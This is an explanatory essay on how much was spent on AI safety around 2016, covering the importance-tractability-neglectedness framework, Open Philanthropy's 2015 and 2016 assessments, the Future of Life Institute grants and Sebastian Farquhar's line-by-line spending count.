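# How much was spent on AI safety around 2016, and whether the field is still neglected

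## What neglectedness means and why spending is used to measure it

Around 2016, the people working to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) had only a few million dollars a year to spend in total. Some people argued that an extra dollar for this work should therefore do an unusual amount of good.

Most estimates of AI safety spending use the term for work meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though some people use it for anything from self-driving cars to biased software. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky announced that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy would make these risks a major priority, and he credited the cause with "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". These three criteria come from the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework,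 a method for comparing causes. The argument that an extra dollar is valuable because total spending is small depends on this framework.

### The framework and its formula

Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The GiveWell Labs staff had to advise a large foundation on what to fund, which meant comparing problems as different as asteroid detection and international migration. Karnofsky's *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) lists the questions they planned to ask about every cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. They were looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability, which didn't require any arithmetic.

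The arithmetic came from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that has since closed. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* dates from December 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, took up his version. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the definitions:

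- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. This is the marginal value of money in the field, as distinct from the average good done per dollar so far.

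If a field already has R dollars, one more dollar increases its resources by the fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is one over current spending. Spending can at least be added up, while importance and tractability both require guesses about the future.

The formula is true by definition, though, so it would hold even for a field in which money achieved nothing. Whether low spending makes an extra dollar more valuable depends on how tractability changes with R. If a 10% increase in resources solves about the same share of the problem in a small field as in a large one, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to existing spending. If small fields gain much less from a 10% increase, the advantage of low spending shrinks or disappears.

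### Why low spending should be good news

The usual reason to expect tractability to hold steady is diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass childhood immunisation. It is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already support it, so it is unlikely to be the best use of a new donor's money.

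How fast the value of an extra dollar falls depends on how returns diminish. The common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. If R is current spending and k is a constant, the share solved grows as k × ln(R), which has a slope of k/R. The value of the next dollar is then the problem's importance times k, divided by current spending.

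Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field might behave this way if it consists of separate problems, some of which take a week to solve and others a decade. He assumes that there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that hard problems are, on average, no more rewarding than easy ones. If people start with the easiest problems, each batch is ten times as hard as the last, so it takes ten times the resources and yields roughly the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore yields about as much as the previous one, and each doubling about as much as the previous doubling.

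Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which they work on everything at once. The model had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. An extra unit of work was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, whereas a logarithmic curve implies a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, its value fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas the curve implies a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The logarithmic curve is a decent approximation in the middle of a field's life, but Cotton-Barratt warns that it can break down towards the beginning or the end. A field with a few million dollars a year is likely to be near the beginning.

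An example with invented numbers shows how strong the conclusion is when the assumption holds. Two problems are equally important, and doubling the resources spent on either would solve 10% of it. One field has $5 million and the other has $500 million. A donor has $1 million to give.

| | $5 million field | $500 million field |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in resources | 20% | 0.2% |
| The same increase, in doublings | 0.263 | 0.0029 |
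| Share of the problem solved | 2.6% | 0.029% |

The $1 million donation does about 91 times as much in the small field as in the large one. The ratio is exactly 100 for the first dollar, but it falls to about 84 by the last because the donation is large relative to the small field's $5 million. The donor would have to give the large field $100 million to achieve the same thing.

That lead would disappear if a doubling of resources solved only about 0.1% of the problem in the small field, compared with 10% in the large one. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that gaps this large are rare. If the baseline is 10% solved per doubling and returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in resources, before 10% of it is solved. Kwa thinks that with that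 increase, more than 10% of most solvable problems would be solved. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved after one doubling, and few important problems are that easy. Most problems should therefore fall between these two levels, within a factor of 100 of one another.

The argument does depend on the logarithmic curve, as its title indicates. Kwa's own counterexample is clearing a heap of rubbish from a back garden. Each load costs the same to haul away regardless of how many came before, so knowing past spending doesn't help a donor predict the effect of the next dollar.

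### What to count

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where two more points mean a tenth of the resources. A problem with $100 million a year of direct spending gets 6, one with $10 million gets 8, and one with $1 million gets 10. The scale also covers staff numbers, with 100 full-time people scoring 8. If spending and staff numbers give different scores, the assessor uses the lower one, because it reflects where most of the resources are.

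The scale is coarse enough that rough spending totals will do, provided they are not wrong by a factor of ten. An error of a factor of two moves the neglectedness score by only 0.6 of a point, and 80,000 Hours treats differences of three points or fewer between problems' combined scores as a close call.

Errors of that size usually come from deciding what belongs in the total. 80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by people who mean to solve the problem, from indirect effort, by people who help to solve it while doing something else. For example, few institutes try to prevent ageing as such, yet most of the progress probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. Similarly, research on making software reliable or verifiable may reduce catastrophic risks from AI, even though the researchers had other reasons for doing it. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort when it measures neglectedness,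 and accounts for indirect effort when it scores tractability. If outsiders are already doing most of the useful work, doubling the small direct budget will not solve much, so the assessor should lower the tractability score. This is consistent, but it means that indirect effort is accounted for in a factor that people have to guess rather than count.

Annual spending also leaves out past and future funding. Cotton-Barratt's curve is based on all the resources a field has ever received, while the scoring table uses spending per year. The two measures give the same comparison between fields that have grown at similar rates. Annual spending is misleading when comparing an old field that has a small current budget with a new one, since researchers in the old field may have solved its easy problems decades ago. If a field is about to receive large sums, some of the work a donor funds today would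 have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours has no general method for handling this beyond advising against extreme scores.

### Where the inference can fail

A field may be neglected because there is nothing useful to do in it, so neglectedness alone doesn't make more research worthwhile. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to attack them.

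The worry applies to more than hopeless causes. If all other donors shared your values, knew everything you know, and sent each dollar where it would do the most good, they would fund the better causes until the next dollar did equal good in each. The causes left with no money would be those where even the first dollar did less. Low spending would then be no reason to favor a cause, and zero spending would be a bad sign. How much neglectedness should count therefore depends on how well other donors choose.

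80,000 Hours accepts the point but replies that society's ways of doing good are far from efficient. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times the research funding. Lead poisoning is a better example because the neglected work turned out to be feasible. Lead causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, and before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it. Yet after a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the local authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had dropped by roughly 30%. Because a funder picked this example to illustrate its own method, it shows that good opportunities can go unfunded in a neglected field, but not how often this happens.

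A field may also be empty because people have different values. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that if you care about some outcome K times more than society does, you should expect work on it to be K times more effective, by your own values, than other investments. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will therefore find many cheap ways to help them, without having to assume that other people are foolish. This explanation is weaker when the disagreement is about facts. If others stay out of AI safety because they doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, their absence is at least weak evidence that they are right.

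A field may also lack people to fund. Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that a shortage of projects ready for funding does not show that a cause has no room for more money, since a funder may have to commit to the cause before anyone proposes a project.

Returns to spending can also rise before they fall. One reply to Kwa's essay gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. When the virus appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so the field was completely neglected. But going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of making a vaccine and getting it to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would. Returns follow the same pattern in political campaigns that need a majority. Another reply came from someone who had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and had to drop it because there was no organisation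 to fund.

80,000 Hours thinks that rising returns are more common within single organisations than across whole problem areas, where they occur only at very small scales, if at all. It also argues that early work provides valuable information, because a problem nobody has tried to solve could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. Early work can also attract later funding, so a first million with no direct result may still be worth spending. These are fair arguments, but the formula still fails when R is close to zero. As R approaches zero, 1/R grows without limit, and nobody believes that the first dollar into an empty field is infinitely valuable. For problems where returns are constant or rising, the philosophers Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that measures how existing work changes the value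 of additional work.

Estimating the three factors separately and multiplying the averages is safe only if the factors are independent, and often they are not. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be huge and hopeless (worth 1,000 units of good, with a doubling of resources solving none of it) or small and easy (worth 10 units, with a doubling solving 20% of it). Average importance is 505 units and average tractability is 10% per doubling, so multiplying them gives 50.5 units of good from a doubling, while the true expectation is 1 unit.

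Careless definitions produce similar errors. Lizka Vaintrob (2025), in *ITN 201*, describes estimates that define a problem broadly when judging its importance but narrowly when adding up the spending. An analyst might value "better decisions in major institutions" by imagining that all of them became wiser, then count only the few people who use that phrase for their job. This leaves out everyone else who improves institutions, so the field looks more neglected than it is. Estimates can also ignore the limits of an approach. Vaintrob thinks that no amount of money for technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, could bring the danger from rogue AI agents close to zero. If so, an estimate that credits such research with the value of removing the whole danger will be too high, even with an accurate count of researchers.

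Vaintrob would fix this by defining the problem to cover only the work that the estimate counts as spending, and lowering the problem's importance to match. Even then, Vaintrob trusts the framework mainly for quick comparisons between well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and would give the result less weight for anything broad or speculative. Coefficient Giving does short investigations of a cause, then longer ones, before it opens a fund. It still reports that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. But it now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago, and it will enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

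## What Open Philanthropy found and claimed in 2015 and 2016

In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff published a short investigation of AI risk that listed five organisations and gave financial figures for two of them. Nine months later, Karnofsky called the cause highly neglected without giving a figure for total spending. He based the claim mostly on a survey of who was working on what, and very little on spending figures.

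### The 2015 investigation

*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015), which shares its title with Karnofsky's later post, was a "shallow" investigation. Staff spend a fixed amount of time on these, stop before answering every question, and use the result to decide which causes to study further. They warned that they had not vetted this one to their usual standard. Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell, so its documents from this period appear under either name.

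The earliest sources the investigation lists are GiveWell's conversations in 2011 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. GiveWell also spoke to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford, helped as scientific advisers. In early 2014, staff interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. Staff started with the impression that philanthropists were paying the subject little attention, but they put their early effort into finding out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments about risk.

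Money takes up one column of one table:

| Organisation | Figure given | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,237,557 | Donations raised in 2014 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | About $1 million | Annual budget for 2013, about £700,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | None (new) | – |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston | None (new) | – |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Stanford | None (new) | – |

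The two figures total about $2.2 million, but the staff did not add them, and there are good reasons not to. They cover different years, and MIRI's figure, from its *2014 review* (2015), is income, while the Future of Humanity Institute's is a budget. Donations can differ a lot from spending. For example, MIRI's 2013 income included an unusual gift of about $525,000. The Future of Humanity Institute studied threats to humanity in general, so some of its £700,000 paid for work on other subjects.

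The table had no figure for the Future of Life Institute, which spent $2.9 million in 2015, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). That is more than the table's two known figures combined. Most of the money went to first instalments of multi-year research grants. The table also left out companies and ordinary computer science departments.

Still, these were small organisations. In July 2015, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant to the Oxford and Cambridge centres. The university expected this to make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. University press offices choose categories that flatter their institutions, but a £1 million grant would not make an institute the largest in its field unless the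 field was small.

Some risks had even less work on them than the table suggests. Amodei told the staff that the effect of advanced AI on military strategy, including nuclear deterrence, might be one of the most serious and least studied dangers. Neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute had made it a major focus.

### Musk's $10 million and the 300 applications

The only large gift in the investigation came from Elon Musk. In January 2015, the volunteer-run Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It also circulated an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", which was signed by the founders of DeepMind and researchers who led AI work at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, that agreement persuaded Musk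 to give $10 million for such research. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre, announced that most of the money was for technical work and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy.

FLI offered about $6 million in a first round. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals and chose 37 proposals in July, after Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000. FLI put the total awarded at $7.1 million in its annual report and at $6.5 million on the page for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The 37 grants itemised in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. The largest was $1.5 million for a policy research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI received two grants totalling $299,310.

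Open Philanthropy's staff reasonably cited the applications as a reason to think that progress was possible, since a few hundred applications at short notice are good evidence that the field did not lack people to fund. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy contributed funding because a $6 million budget would have forced FLI to reject promising proposals.

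The $100 million in requests is much weaker evidence of how neglected AI safety was, because applying took little effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget description of up to 200 words, and a CV. Eligible subjects included privacy, labour market forecasts and the ethics of self-driving cars, which mostly fall outside AI safety in the narrow sense. Funded projects included a $200,000 study of AI threats to the financial system and a $69,000 project on AI and the future of work.

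Proposal quality fell off well before $100 million. GiveWell staff found significantly fewer very strong proposals than they had expected from FLI's poll of its reviewers on how many first-round proposals were good. Their $1,186,000 was enough to fund every proposal that the review panel rated among the strongest, so top-rated proposals ran out at about $7 million. That figure may slightly understate demand. FLI had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the money no longer justified the paperwork.

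In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff judged that eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the funding. Staff had also become more worried about researchers presenting their existing work as safety research. However, they identified nine promising projects that probably would not have happened without the programme, though they had not studied any of them in depth.

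Even when a field has much more money, grant programmes can still attract far more applicants than they can fund. The UK government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, with £27 million available for alignment research, and announced a first 60 grants. That is less than 8% of applications, compared with about 12% for FLI. If a lower success rate meant more neglect, alignment research would have become more neglected as its funding grew.

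### Karnofsky's argument in May 2016

In the neglectedness section of his post, Karnofsky wrote that universities and companies were putting substantial and growing resources into AI research, but that most of this work did not aim to reduce risks. He wrote that only a few organisations had that aim, and that most of them had ties to effective altruism. Few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research, and some of the organisations could use a lot more money.

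Karnofsky did not expect mainstream researchers to fill the gap unprompted, because the culture and institutions of their field gave them little incentive to think about these risks. Some private labs had expressed informal interest, and many strong academics had applied for the FLI grants, but he thought there was little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open technical questions. This comparison matters more to a donor than a raw total, because a small problem needs only a small budget. It is also harder to check, and Karnofsky did not quantify either the work or the questions.

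He also wanted institutions with real policy expertise to do more work on how governments and companies should respond to "transformative AI". He had defined this term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Among the other funders, Musk was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, a nonprofit AI research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. Government funders had some interest but seemed heavily constrained, and individual donors gave less or cared about other parts of the problem. He concluded that the cause was "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists".

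Karnofsky gave no dollar total for AI safety in the body of the post. He referred to a survey of researchers, funders and institutions that Open Philanthropy would publish later, and he expected it to be largely consistent with the 2015 one. Readers who wanted figures in May 2016 therefore had to use the earlier table, which contained two numbers.

Karnofsky was most concerned about deliberate misuse of transformative AI and about catastrophic accidents. He thought unemployment and inequality caused by automation were somewhat less neglected.

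### Money, experts and philanthropists

Karnofsky argued that little money was going into AI safety, that few machine learning experts were working on it, and that few other philanthropists were funding it. People often conflate these three claims, but any one of them could be true without the others. For example, a company could spend heavily on safety without any philanthropist being involved, and a well-funded institute could fail to hire anyone with machine learning experience.

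Open Philanthropy's staff had little numerical evidence for "little money", but the claim only has to be roughly right. MIRI's and the Future of Humanity Institute's figures, plus FLI's spending in 2015, come to about $5 million. This total is rough because it mixes three different years and some of FLI's grants went to the other two organisations. But the staff would have had to overlook about $45 million a year for the score on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale to be wrong by two points. Whether they overlooked that much depends mainly on how much company and university research belongs in the total.

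Open Philanthropy's evidence about machine-learning experts came from conversations with 25 of the 35 AI researchers it approached over about two months in early 2016. It approached people it did not already know well and made a particular effort to find sceptics. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most did not seem to have spent significant time on the risks of AI, although they generally supported Open Philanthropy's plans. A few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. Their absence makes the support look broader than it was, but it hardly affects the finding that few experts were working on the problem.

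The open letter seems to count against this, since its signatories included some of the best-known people in machine learning. Staff were unsure in 2015 how many signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. They argued that the problem deserved to be taken more seriously if the signatories did mean this, and that if they didn't, the experts were not paying attention, which was also a reason for concern. Because staff saw a reason for concern under either reading, the letter itself gives their argument little support. The interviews are better evidence because they covered what researchers had spent time on.

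It was also debatable whether machine-learning experts were the people the field lacked. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles. Dietterich had been less sure, according to GiveWell (2014). He thought AI safety would need people from other fields, and pointed out that the developers of jet propulsion may not have been well placed to judge whether it would be used for speed records or bombers.

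A shortage of experts is also harder to fix with money. Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make, and he said Open Philanthropy's bet on AI was mainly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than its funds. He hoped to get more people with technical training thinking about the risks, even if the first projects came to nothing.

The claim about philanthropists had the best support. Large private donors to such a small field are few and easy to notice, and Open Philanthropy had co-funded the field's first formal grant competition. But its staff knew the field largely through effective altruism. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, worked at GiveWell, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition, later ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants. The staff were likely to know about every donor in their own circle but could more easily have missed one outside it. Karnofsky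 worried that an "echo chamber" might exaggerate the importance of the cause, not that it might lead them to miss donors.

Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly to reduce the risks from AI. Karnofsky mentioned it mainly to explain where Musk's attention had gone, which left a gap among funders for Open Philanthropy to fill. But any money Musk spent on safety research at OpenAI would still count as safety spending, and Karnofsky did not estimate how much of OpenAI's work was safety research.

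Press coverage had grown quickly, and FLI counted more than 1,000 articles about itself or its work in 2015. Karnofsky considered this little evidence that the problem was being dealt with. He thought the amount of work being done was still well short of what would be productive, and that some of the coverage was exaggerated and might lead to premature regulation.

One of Karnofsky's reservations was that the case for neglectedness, though fairly strong, "leaves plenty of room for doubt". Several well-funded labs and many researchers had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and if they went on to cover every useful approach, Open Philanthropy's grants would be superfluous. In its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy had raised a similar concern that other people might do the most important work later, once the danger was closer and easier to understand.

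A year later, Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, reported that neglectedness "still looks really high". Interest in human-level AI had grown, and Dewey had thought it quite possible that other funders would move into the field, but few had. The labs were more active, and Dewey praised a new collaboration, which Open Philanthropy was not funding, between the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI systems with human feedback.

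## The line-by-line count of spending from 2014 to 2017

Open Philanthropy's 2015 table had two financial figures. In February 2017, Sebastian Farquhar published a 45-line count of the field's spending. Farquhar had written a policy paper with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and FLI paid for his project. These ties gave him good access to the field, but he was not an outsider.

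According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), where his article appeared, the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Spending had roughly doubled twice in two years. Farquhar broke the totals down by type of work, in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
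| Technical, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| *All technical AI safety* | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | – |
| **Total** | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

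Technical AI safety made up $4.66 million of the 2016 total, or 71%. The strategy row covers research on how AI development might go and what governments and labs should do about it. The last row is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making.

Farquhar also released the spreadsheet behind the table, so anyone can redo the sum. Many of its entries are guesses, and a few look wrong.

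### What counted, and in which year

Farquhar included organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He counted a project if the people running it described it this way or if others in the field told him it belonged. If an organisation worked on several subjects, he estimated the share of its projects that concerned AI safety.

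He left out near-term AI policy, as well as computer scientists who studied verification, control, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. He accepted that some of their research might be relevant, but its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to find. 80,000 Hours makes much the same distinction between direct and indirect effort. The distinction matters a great deal because university computer science budgets are far larger than $6.56 million.

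In practice the rule was looser. FLI's 2015 grants account for 32 of the 45 lines, and some of them have little to do with superintelligence. One paid for work at Carnegie Mellon University on faster verification of AI-based systems that control physical machinery, and another for a Stanford project on the transition to an AI economy. Farquhar seems to have included projects like these because FLI funded them. He would presumably have left out the Carnegie Mellon project if a government agency had paid for it.

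Farquhar also tried to count money when people did the work rather than when a funder announced the grant. For example, Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, and Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Farquhar entered $0.05 million for the center in 2016 and $0.50 million in 2017. Counting the whole grant in 2016 would have raised that year's total to about $12.1 million. Counting FLI's 37 grants in full in 2015 would have tripled that year's total, to almost $10 million.

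Farquhar's method measures effort better than totals by date of award, which would jump around with a few funders' decisions and would not track how many people were at work. But it leaves out unspent money, which matters to donors. By the end of 2016 the Berkeley centre had about $5.5 million unspent, so a new gift to it would have been worth less. The investment analyst Ben Hoskin made this point in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, a comparison of AI risk organisations published in December 2016. He thought that if the centre could not produce much research with over $5 million, more money was unlikely to help.

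### Spreading the FLI grants over time

FLI's grants ran for up to three years, so Farquhar had to estimate when the money was spent. He assumed that every grantee spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He based these percentages on aggregate data but shifted the spending slightly later, because money usually takes months to get through a university's bureaucracy. He warned that the schedule would be wrong for individual grants.

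Farquhar's schedule was quite wrong for AI Impacts, a small project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the project's $49,310 grant would pay for a year of work from September 2015. On that plan, the grant would pay for about $33,000 of work in 2016 and none in 2017. Farquhar's schedule puts about $18,000 in 2016, $15,000 in 2017 and $16,000 later.

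Farquhar's assumed split was more accurate for MIRI's own research grant of $250,000. MIRI expected about $100,000 of this (40%) in its 2016 budget and a final $80,000 (32%) later, close to Farquhar's 37% and 31%. But that leaves roughly $70,000 for 2015, for which he assumed nothing.

Other projects probably started in 2015 too. When the Future of Life Institute announced the grants in *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015), it expected most of the research to begin by September. If all 32 grants on Farquhar's list ran evenly for three years from that month, grantees would have spent 11% of the money in 2015 and 33% in 2016. The 2016 total would fall by less than $0.2 million, to about $6.4 million, but the 2015 total would rise by about $0.5 million, to $3.8 million. Growth between the two years would be 68%, compared with 100% in Farquhar's totals.

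The schedule hardly affects the level of spending in 2016, but it greatly affects the apparent growth. The 32 grants account for $1.75 million of the $3.28 million increase between 2015 and 2016, partly because Farquhar counted them all as starting in January 2016. New projects rarely spend at their full rate from the first month, so the true growth rate was probably between the two figures.

### Where the $6.56 million went

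The 2016 column of the spreadsheet adds up as follows:

| | $ million | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.75 | MIRI's published budget |
| DeepMind | 1.00 | Guessed staff time |
| FHI, apart from its strategy centre | 0.70 | A conversation |
| FHI's strategy centre | 0.50 | An announced grant |
| OpenAI | 0.45 | Guessed staff time |
| Google Brain | 0.15 | Guessed staff time |
| 32 FLI grants | 1.75 | 37% of each award |
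| Six other small lines | 0.24 | Mixed |
| **Total** | 6.54 | |

Farquhar rounded each line to the nearest $10,000, which presumably explains the missing $0.02 million. The largest of the 32 grants contributes only $0.13 million.

MIRI's figure is the most solid. MIRI (2016) put that year's budget at about $1.75 million, up from $1.65 million in 2015 and $950,000 in 2014. It employed seven technical researchers and had hired two more to start within months. The budget comes to about $250,000 for each of the seven, but much of the money went to other things. *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) set out an earlier plan to spend $1,825,000 over the following year. The plan allotted $850,000 to pay and benefits for research staff, $475,000 to pay and benefits for administrators, $250,000 to research events, and $250,000 to office rent and other business costs.

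Farquhar probably counted some of MIRI's money twice. MIRI's budget included the roughly $100,000 it expected from FLI, but the spreadsheet lists both the full budget and, on a separate line, about $90,000 from the FLI grant. Farquhar had tried to avoid double-counting, but warned that he might have failed because so much money passed through a second funder. He did avoid it in a larger case, FHI's strategy centre, which Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for through FLI and which he entered only once, under strategy.

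The Oxford figures are less certain. Farquhar counted $1.20 million for FHI and its strategy centre together. Hoskin reported that FHI spent £1.1 million in 2016, or about $1.38 million. If Hoskin's figure includes the centre, Farquhar counted about 87% of the institute's spending as AI safety.

That seems too high. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists four core areas: technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy", which covers broad questions about humanity's long-term future, including the ethics of the far future and why we see no sign of aliens. The institute had also hired a biological weapons specialist and two philosophers who were to set up a centre for effective altruism. Farquhar also put the whole institute under strategy, though its staff did technical work too. For example, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind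 published a method for interrupting an AI system without the system learning from the interruptions. Some of the $0.70 million therefore belongs in the technical row, and the part spent on work unrelated to AI should be left out of the total.

A few entries are probably too low. Farquhar counted $0.04 million for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, based on the 2016 share of its FLI grant. Hoskin found that the institute spent about $170,000 in 2016, some of it on AI and some on subjects like food supply after a disaster. Even if all of it had gone to AI, the total would rise by only $0.13 million.

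A group with a low budget can also do a fair amount of work. Farquhar guessed $0.02 million for the Global Politics of AI group, which Allan Dafoe of Yale and Carrick Flynn of FHI had set up. According to FHI's review, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

### Company researchers at $300,000 each

No company published a budget for AI safety. Farquhar talked to some of the researchers and to people outside the companies, guessed how much time each researcher spent on safety, and multiplied by $300,000 a year, a figure meant to cover pay, overheads and computing. He called the estimates very rough.

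He assumed half a person for Google Brain ($0.15 million) and one and a half people for OpenAI ($0.45 million). His note on OpenAI consists of two sets of initials and a question mark, and the initials fit Paul Christiano at full time and Dario Amodei at half time. He based DeepMind's $1.00 million on one established researcher and three new hires. In the article, he put DeepMind's team at three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, and OpenAI's and Google Brain's at 0.5 to 1.5 each. Adding MIRI's seven gives between 11 and 14 full-time technical researchers at the four organisations.

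Farquhar's DeepMind figure doesn't follow his own rule about dating. He noted that most of the new hires arrived at the end of the year. Bensinger (2016) announced two of them in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* on 23 December: Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, and Jan Leike, who had been at FHI. At Farquhar's rate, one researcher for a full year and three for a month each would have cost $0.375 million. His figure of $1.00 million is closer to what the team would cost in 2017.

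Farquhar also entered $0.15 million for OpenAI in 2015, enough to pay one person for six months, although OpenAI only started that December. The 2016 figure may be too high as well, because Hoskin mentioned in December 2016 that Christiano was "now at OpenAI", which suggests that he had not been there all year.

The estimated cost per person, by contrast, is probably too low. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could get $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock at big technology companies. Those figures exclude overhead such as desks and computers. OpenAI's tax filing showed that it paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, including a signing bonus.

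DeepMind's accounts allow a better check. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) gives £104.7 million, or $137 million, for staff and related costs in 2016. Feldman (2017), in *AI Engineers Commanding Six-Figure Salaries*, cites a figure of $345,000 per employee, calculated by dividing nearly the same sum among 400 employees. DeepMind also paid a £41.1 million fee for things such as buildings and computer systems. Including the fee brings the cost to about $477,000 per employee. At that rate, the three companies' safety work would have cost $2.54 million in 2016, about $0.94 million more than Farquhar estimated.

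OpenAI spent less per employee, at about $212,000, based on spending of about $11 million in its first year and 52 employees in 2016. Many of them had probably not worked the full year, and as a non-profit OpenAI could not offer stock. Farquhar's $300,000 lies between the two labs' figures, but is more likely to be too low than too high because DeepMind accounts for most of the company spending in his count.

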